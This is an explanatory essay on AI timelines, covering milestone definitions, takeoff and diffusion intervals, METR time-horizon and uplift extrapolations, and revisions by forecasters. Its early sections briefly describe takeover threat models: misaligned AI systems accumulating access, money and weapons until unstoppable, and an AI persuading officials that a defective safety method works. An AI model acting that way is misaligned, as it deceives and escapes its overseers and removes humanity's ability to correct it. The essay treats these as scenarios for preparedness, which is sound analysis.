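# How Much AI Takeover and Diffusion Scenarios Depend on When Superintelligence Arrives

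## The dates and intervals that a scenario depends on

An AI scenario is a dated story about how AI might develop and what would happen to people as it does. Research groups and governments write scenarios to find out what they would need to prepare for. Most scenarios state or imply a date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many of the later steps depend on that date, because they depend on the chips, laws and companies that exist when superintelligence arrives. A writer who moves the date from 2028 to 2040 has to work out how much of the story is still plausible.

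In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual plot starts inside one company, which automates its programming and then its research. Its AI systems improve quickly, but their goals differ from those their developers intended, and the developers notice too late or never. The systems then gather access, money, allies or weapons until nobody can stop them. One of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, roughly follows this plot. (2027 was the year they considered single most likely for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive; their median dates were later.) In slower versions, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without anyone seizing power.

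In a diffusion scenario, AI spreads from laboratories into products, organisations and daily life at a speed that people and organisations set. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor laid out the main version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, with people in control throughout. They reject fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, so they give no date for it. Their scenario still depends implicitly on timing, because it holds only if no system arrives during those decades that can overcome the obstacles slowing diffusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to set the pace of the effects.

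### What people mean by "AGI"

The date when AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another definition, transformative AI, requires a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A laboratory's system could meet the OpenAI definition before any customer had used it, but it would count as transformative only after the world had changed on that scale.

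The wording of a question alone can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. That can't be the whole explanation, since an occupation is automatable as soon as machines could do it, whether or not anyone puts them to work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that answers in the same survey also shifted a lot depending on whether researchers were asked how likely an outcome was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given likelihood. The group suspects that most experts have not thought much about the matter.

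The Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The table's plain-language definition of the Automated Coder is based on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and its definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher is based on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the AI Futures Project's model |
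|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than the AI | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on the AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, the AI picks and interprets experiments as well as a research staff who all match the company's best; it must also qualify as an AC |
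| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In those jobs, the AI's margin over the best human is twice the best human's margin over the median professional |

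An AC speeds up running experiments, and a SAR adds the ability to choose which ones to run. For superintelligence, the Project measures the margins in standard deviations. If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be 9 above it. No human is anywhere near 9, so this threshold is more a point on a scale than something one could check by comparison with people.

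All of the tests concern what the AI could do if it were dropped into the present day, so the definitions don't depend on diffusion. TED-AI exists once it *could* automate 95% of remote jobs, even if it has automated none. Mowshowitz (2026) departs from this vocabulary in *Quickly, There's No Time* by already applying the word "superintelligence" to the SAR, so a claim there about superintelligence in 2027 is weaker than the same claim about ASI.

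### Four quantities

The arrival date is when AI first reaches a stated milestone, probably inside the company that built it. Nobody knows this date, so an estimate should be a probability distribution. It should also state the condition it assumes. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that the SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a treaty that delayed it until 2035 would not prove them wrong.

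Takeoff is the period from the SAR to superintelligence. It is fast if it lasts a year or less and slow if it lasts longer. Other writers define it differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an older essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start it at AI near the human level and end it when AI far exceeds humans in almost all areas. The AI Futures Project often starts it at the AC. If the AC arrives in January 2028, the SAR in January 2029 and superintelligence in July 2029, takeoff is fast when measured from the SAR (six months) but slow when measured from the AC (eighteen months). Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to look at progress in physical technology. She measures how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics make per calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual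 work of their scientists.

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability existing and its being in wide use. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, uses law firms to distinguish diffusion from the stages before it. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and law firms widely adopting the tool is diffusion. Lags vary widely. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first use of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot takes much less work than rebuilding a factory, so an estimate of a lag also needs to state its endpoint. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be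 right. Together, the two predictions imply a lag of about fifteen years.

The remaining interval is the time needed to prepare safeguards and institutions. This preparation includes research on making AI do what people intend, ways to check that it does, security against theft, laws, and agencies able to enforce them. Some credible forecasters put AGI one to four years away, and Sarma and colleagues warn that if so, much of the preparation they describe may come too late.

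Preparation can start today, whereas takeoff and diffusion start with the SAR. If the SAR arrives on date *T*, takeoff lasts *K*, and SAR-level AI takes *D* to diffuse, then superintelligence arrives at *T* + *K* and SAR-level AI is in wide use at *T* + *D*. Wide use comes before superintelligence if *D* < *K*, regardless of *T*. Safeguards that are ready on date *S* come before superintelligence if *S* < *T* + *K*, so the date of the SAR matters a great deal for this comparison.

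In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben both expect the SAR in mid-2028 and assume that serious preparation starts in January 2027.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| SAR arrives | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| Length of takeoff | 6 months | 6 years |
| Diffusion lag | 5 years | 3 years |
| Preparation needed | 4 years | 3 years |
| Superintelligence arrives | January 2029 | mid-2034 |
| Safeguards ready | January 2031 | January 2030 |
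| SAR-level AI in wide use | mid-2033 | mid-2031 |

Ana and Ben agree on when AI will be able to do AI research, but they disagree about the conditions in which superintelligence will arrive, and asking only for the first date would miss this. Ana expects superintelligence two years before the safeguards are ready, when the economy has barely begun to use the AI that produced it. Ben expects the safeguards to have been ready for four and a half years by then, and SAR-level AI to be an ordinary part of working life.

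Cotra thinks that much of the real disagreement about AI risk is over how quickly the world changes once AI reaches a given capability. Her example supposes that AI can do all of science's intellectual work by mid-2028. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone, becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then takes months or less to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop must also include the physical side of AI, such as making chips, and the world takes some years to become unrecognisable. Many people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all.

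### The point of no return

The date that matters most in a takeover scenario is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That table doesn't include it. Mowshowitz separates six things that a timeline might measure: the time until AI has a given capability, until it has an effect in the physical world, until it runs AI research with humans out of the loop, until the point of no return, until a visible takeover, and until everyone is dead. The point of no return is probably more of a period than a moment.

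The point of no return may come well before AI's effects show up in economic statistics. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that different sets of AI capabilities speed up economic growth and cause a point of no return, each after its own lag, and that there is no particular reason for the two to coincide. To speed up the world economy, somebody has to design products, build factories and beat established firms. To take control, an AI may only have to neutralise its opposition, for instance by helping to persuade officials that a defective safety method works. An AI that costs a million dollars a day is useless for replacing most workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction.

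Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth only picked up around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, and grants that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. Since the two can happen at different times, a scenario needs a separate line for each date. Ben's world is also less safe than it looked, because safeguards that were ready in 2030 would be no use if AI systems weaker than superintelligence caused a point of no return in 2029.

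### Moving the date

One can test how far a scenario depends on its date by listing its steps, moving the date, and checking which steps still hold. Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans, and considers a plan bad if it depends on superintelligence not arriving until after 2027, or if it fails, with no fallback, when superintelligence takes longer.

Ana's scenario has three steps after the SAR arrives: superintelligence follows within six months, the safeguards are unfinished when it arrives, and SAR-level AI is not yet in wide use. If the SAR arrives in mid-2033 instead of mid-2028 and the other assumptions stay the same, superintelligence arrives in January 2034. The safeguards have been ready since January 2031, so the second step fails. Wide use slips to mid-2038, so the third step still holds. Five more years would seem to solve Ana's main problem.

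That conclusion assumes that people can do all of the preparation in advance, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to doubt. Safety researchers do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their early work may not apply. Suppose that two of Ana's four years of preparation have to wait until researchers have the SAR in front of them. With the original date, the preparation still ends in January 2031, after two years of general work ending in January 2029 and two years of specific work. With the SAR in mid-2033, the specific work ends in mid-2035, a year and a half after superintelligence arrives. The second step holds again. The date makes no difference here either, since safeguards are now in time only if takeoff lasts at least two years, whenever it starts.

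Moving a date alone is simple arithmetic and worth doing first. The more useful test is to move it together with everything else that will have changed by then, including chips, robots, adoption, rivals, law and safety research. In Ana's case, five more years of adoption would mean that weaker AI had spread much further by the time the SAR arrived, so workplaces would look quite different from those of 2028, even though the third step, read strictly, would still hold. Rival companies might have caught up or dropped out. Legislatures would have had five more years to act, though they might not have done so.

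The length of takeoff may also change with the date, though it is not clear in which direction. Cotra expects later takeoffs to be slower. The AI Futures Project found the same pattern in its December 2025 model. Takeoff was very fast in 17% of all simulations, meaning that each doubling of AI's boost to research took at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among simulations where a superhuman coder (a more demanding version of the AC) arrived in 2027, the share was 35%. But the Project had partly written this link into the model by hand, and Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, was not sure that the link was right. A later takeoff could instead be extremely fast, because far more computing power will be available by then and the first methods to cross the threshold may use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

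The reason the date moved also matters. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence might also arrive in 2040 because the research turned out to be hard. In that case, the two governments might have no agreement, and the companies might have spent those ten years racing one another.

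## Estimating when superintelligence will arrive

Few forecasters estimate the date of superintelligence directly. Most first estimate when AI will automate coding or AI research, then add an estimate of how long takeoff will last. They start with these milestones because companies and outside evaluators can already measure progress towards them. To date the milestone, forecasters usually extrapolate a growing quantity, such as the length of the tasks AI can do. This requires the quantity's present value, its growth rate and a guess at the value it will have when the milestone arrives. Which of these three is hardest to estimate depends on the method.

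### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before AI tends to fail at it. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates this time for each task, most of which involve software, then fits a curve for each AI that predicts its chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. An AI with a 27-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert 27 hours, though the AI may finish or fail much sooner.

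From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 7 months, according to METR (2026). It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated the same growth rate. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable part of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

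Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which would happen in September 2027 at the current pace. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which would happen around October 2028, or in mid-2030 if the doubling time goes back to 7 months.

It is hard to know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it is unclear whether any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo had required an 80% horizon (the length of task that AI completes four times out of five) of three years, but cut this to one year in spring 2026 after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing the threshold by three removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the current pace. Whether growth stays exponential matters more. One argument is that doubling times must eventually get shorter and shorter, because an AI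 that could do any task would have an infinite horizon. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about how quickly they shorten can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

Measurement errors seem to have only a modest effect on the trend in METR's time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

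Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the assumption of a steady rise was close to right. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the recent growth does not come from the easier range.

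Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the current pace. METR had few tasks that long, and had often estimated how long they would take people instead of measuring it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation had taken people 8 hours or less.

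Finally, the method assumes that success on test tasks carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would trail the chart by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

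### Coding uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, in this case the work of programmers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project now prefers it to time horizons because the uplift that corresponds to an AC is less uncertain than the time horizon. An AI that can replace a company's programmers must be speeding up coding a great deal. However, current uplift is hard to measure.

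The simple model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 has three parameters. It assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all, so (uplift − 1) is the speed that AI has added. If *u* is the uplift now, *A* the uplift at AC and *d* the doubling time, then

waiting time = *d* × log₂[(*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

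Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for present uplift, 20x for uplift at AC and 5 months for the doubling time of the added speed (uplift minus 1). The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. With these estimates, uplift reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November, 17x in April 2028 and 20x in May 2028. The table shows the results for other inputs.

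| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.89 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |

Cutting six weeks from the doubling time makes the AC arrive six months earlier. Lowering present uplift from 2x to 1.2x delays it by a year, because the added speed is then a fifth as large and has to double another 2.3 times. The threshold matters much less. Using 32x, the threshold in the median case of the Project's full model, delays the AC by only four months.

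Each of the alternative values has some support. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research and development work as a whole.

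In the same staff surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The added speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25x to 3x, which suggests a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest answers followed the release of an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

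Staff may well exaggerate, but exaggerating by a constant factor would not affect the doubling time. If everyone always reports three times the speed that AI really adds, then a reported 1.25x is really 1.08x and a reported 4x is really 2x, but the added speed has still grown twelvefold. The surveys are therefore better evidence about growth than about the present level, unless the exaggeration has also been growing, which is possible in a company where enthusiasm for AI is rising.

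The main difference between the full model and this one is that the full model's doubling time shortens as AI does more of the coding and speeds up its own development. This is one reason Kokotajlo's overall median for the AC, as of August, was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's estimate.

### Revenue and the share of research that AI does

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift because companies have to record it. Lifland and colleagues relate the annualised revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow, and use a median of 5x to 7x a year.

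Nobody knows what a company with an AC would earn, so assume $1 trillion a year for illustration. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026. It would reach $1 trillion in March 2028 if it grew 6x a year, or in November 2027 if it grew 10x a year. If the threshold were $3 trillion, Anthropic would reach it in November 2028 at 6x a year. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than for research, so it could rise quickly without AI getting much closer to automating anything.

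A forecaster can also extrapolate the share of research that AI already does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The endpoint seems to be 100%, but the forecast date depends on the shape of the curve. Taking the February figure as 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which adoption of a new technology usually follows, reaches 90% in early 2027 and then flattens. The last few per cent could take much longer than either curve implies if they contain the work that AI is worst at. Leading a project under supervision also doesn't show that an AI is reliable enough for a company to let it work unsupervised.

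In August, Kokotajlo compared the dates for the AC based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. They nearly coincided, which he took as some reason for more confidence. It is not a strong reason, because he chose the parameters for all three estimates, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views.

### Expert judgement

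Another approach, besides extrapolating, is to ask people who know the subject. Their recent record is poor, mostly because they expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and a forecaster who assumed that whatever they expected in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

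Some forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date by which they expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

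This doesn't justify moving every expert forecast earlier. Most of the questions concerned benchmarks and revenue, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. People can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January prediction, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between.

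### How far one group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough that one can see how much they move.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | AC |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | AC |
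| November 2026 | in 2027 | in 2027 | SAR |

The first row dates from the release of *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve itself very quickly, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario, but they kept the story in 2027. Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

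Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts later by December 2025, but in April 2026 they moved them earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They were also impressed by how useful coding agents had become. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

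In August 2026 the Project also checked events against *AI 2027* and found them running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, and Kokotajlo estimated that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. A single figure for pace makes it easy to shift the scenario's dates, but it doesn't show which developments are late. Revenue had kept up well, while uplift was far behind, partly because the Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In the scenario, China had also consolidated its AI companies by mid-2026, but in reality it had not.

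The largest revision came in November, less than three months later. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by 1.7x, which meant that real progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is much harder than making each employee 1.7x as productive, since progress also depends on computing power. In Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4%.

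Using several methods, they all now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
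| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data from the same company, some of it self-reported by staff. The February date deserves particular caution because the model gave a 1.7x effect a very low probability, so the date comes from a small and atypical set of simulations. If the model was wrong about how automation speeds up research, the simulations that happened to match the November estimate may be wrong about what comes next. The Project looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. When it also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

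Since a SAR must also qualify as an AC, Lifland's median for the AC moved from January 2030 to 2027 at the latest. That is a shift of at least two years in three months, and of at least four years in the eleven months from December 2025, when his median was early 2032. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years over the same eleven months. Earlier revisions were mostly between half a year and two years, in both directions. Both forecasters think about the question full time. Even so, an author who has borrowed a date from one of their posts should expect it to be off by two years fairly soon, and perhaps by four.

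For a scenario that puts the SAR in 2028, a sensible minimum is to rerun it with the SAR in 2027, 2030 and 2032. The test should also include a much later date, because the forecasters' distributions have long tails. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and a range from January 2027 to January 2050. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Someone who had copied only Lifland's median would have been unprepared in November, because they would have had no version of the scenario set in 2027, a year his range included.

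New evidence can shift the expected date of the SAR more than the expected date of superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

### Other forecasters and their milestones

Other people's dates cover more than a decade, though they are not all dates for the same thing.

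| Forecaster | Date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, a forecasting group | about 2028 | Superhuman AI |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | by 2030 | AI that matches the best experts in every field |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford | 2038 (median) | AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | 2040 (median) | Full automation |

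Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to 2028, one of the revisions that Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. "Superhuman AI" is the loosest of the four descriptions and could mean anything from a SAR to superintelligence. Patel's milestone is close to TED-AI. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he announced that he had changed his mind and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers sooner, within a couple of years.

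Erdil's 2040 figure only partly reflects disagreement with the AI Futures Project. In the same November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, which a scenario writer who used only the 2040 figure would miss. Full automation may require robots and factories as well as software, so it could come years after TED-AI even if the Project were right about everything up to that point.

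Ord chose a milestone to mark the deadline for making AI safe, which puts it nearer to the point of no return than to any of the Project's definitions. He gave the date in July 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. One of his reasons for such a wide range applies to every method of extrapolation. AI has repeatedly gone from poor to excellent on a benchmark, only for people to discover another ability that it lacked, and nobody knows how many such abilities remain. Recent progress has also been fastest where a computer can check the answer, and he doubts it will carry over to work where the only way to learn is by trying things in the world. If he is right, the SAR could be late even if every coding trend continues, because choosing good experiments is much harder to check than code.

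### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier documentation implied an adjustment for slowdowns, although some of them had in practice assumed that none would happen. Comparisons with the older forecasts are therefore a little unreliable.

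The two wordings also differ in how they treat unintended slowdowns. A war that cut off the supply of chips would hold AI back, but it wouldn't be a deliberate slowdown of AI. If the SAR then failed to arrive in 2027, the November forecast would be wrong, whereas the August wording seems to exclude such cases.

An unconditional forecast requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay AI. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, a 20% chance that governments or companies do slow down in time to matter, and a 10% chance of the SAR by then if they do. The unconditional chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. This is only 10 percentage points below the no-slowdown forecast because there is little time left for anyone to act before 2028.

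The gap between the no-slowdown forecast and the unconditional forecast grows for later dates. For example, the same forecaster might give an 85% chance of the SAR by the end of 2030 without a slowdown, but a 40% chance of a slowdown by then, which would cut the chance of the SAR to 30%. The unconditional chance would be 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 30%, or 63%, which is 22 points lower than the no-slowdown forecast.

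Governments are more likely to intervene to slow AI down if it improves alarmingly fast, so a slowdown would mostly delay the SAR in worlds where it would otherwise have arrived earliest. But a government that is afraid of falling behind a rival may respond to the same progress by spending more. None of the extrapolations can be used to predict which reaction is more likely, because that depends on politics.

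This may explain some of the gap between Ord's forecast and the Project's. Ord considers it a common mistake to forecast when AI *could* arrive instead of when it *will*, so his 2038 date presumably allows for slowdowns that the Project's dates exclude. A scenario in which nobody intervenes should use a conditional date. A scenario with a treaty or a pause should use the conditional date only for the part before it, then add the delay. Using an unconditional date there would count the slowdown twice, once in the forecast and again in the plot.

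## Checking the estimate against evidence and critics

The November 2026 forecasts moved mostly because of one piece of evidence, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This makes them a good example of how to check a date, which involves finding out what METR measured and then working out how far the date would move if one of METR's critics were right.

### What METR measured

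METR's team had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, use of AI and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the data covered both released and unreleased models.

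METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models may not be improving as quickly at messier work.

The main public evidence comes from a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x.

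To see what this does to a date, suppose that the SAR is 30 index points away (an invented number). The trend line on METR's graph now rises by 29 points a year, according to the forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Counting from the start of November 2026, and applying each ratio to that earlier pace:

| Acceleration | Points per year | Months needed | SAR arrives |
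|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest estimate) | 17 | 21 | August 2028 |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 21 | 17 | April 2028 |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 29 | 12 | November 2027 |
| 2.9x (highest estimate) | 44 | 8 | July 2027 |

The choice of method changes the estimate by about a year if the pace stays constant, but whether it stays constant matters more. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it, but if the acceleration came from a one-time event at Anthropic, the pace may stay where it is.

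METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real progress. Only the first interpretation would be a reason to move the date later.

The shape of the curve is also disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with progress otherwise unchanged. The public models alone would allow that reading. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7x, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to 1.9x. But dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed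 by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. A forecaster who extends the 1.9x line may therefore be mistaking part of a one-time jump for a lasting increase in the rate.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR said Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

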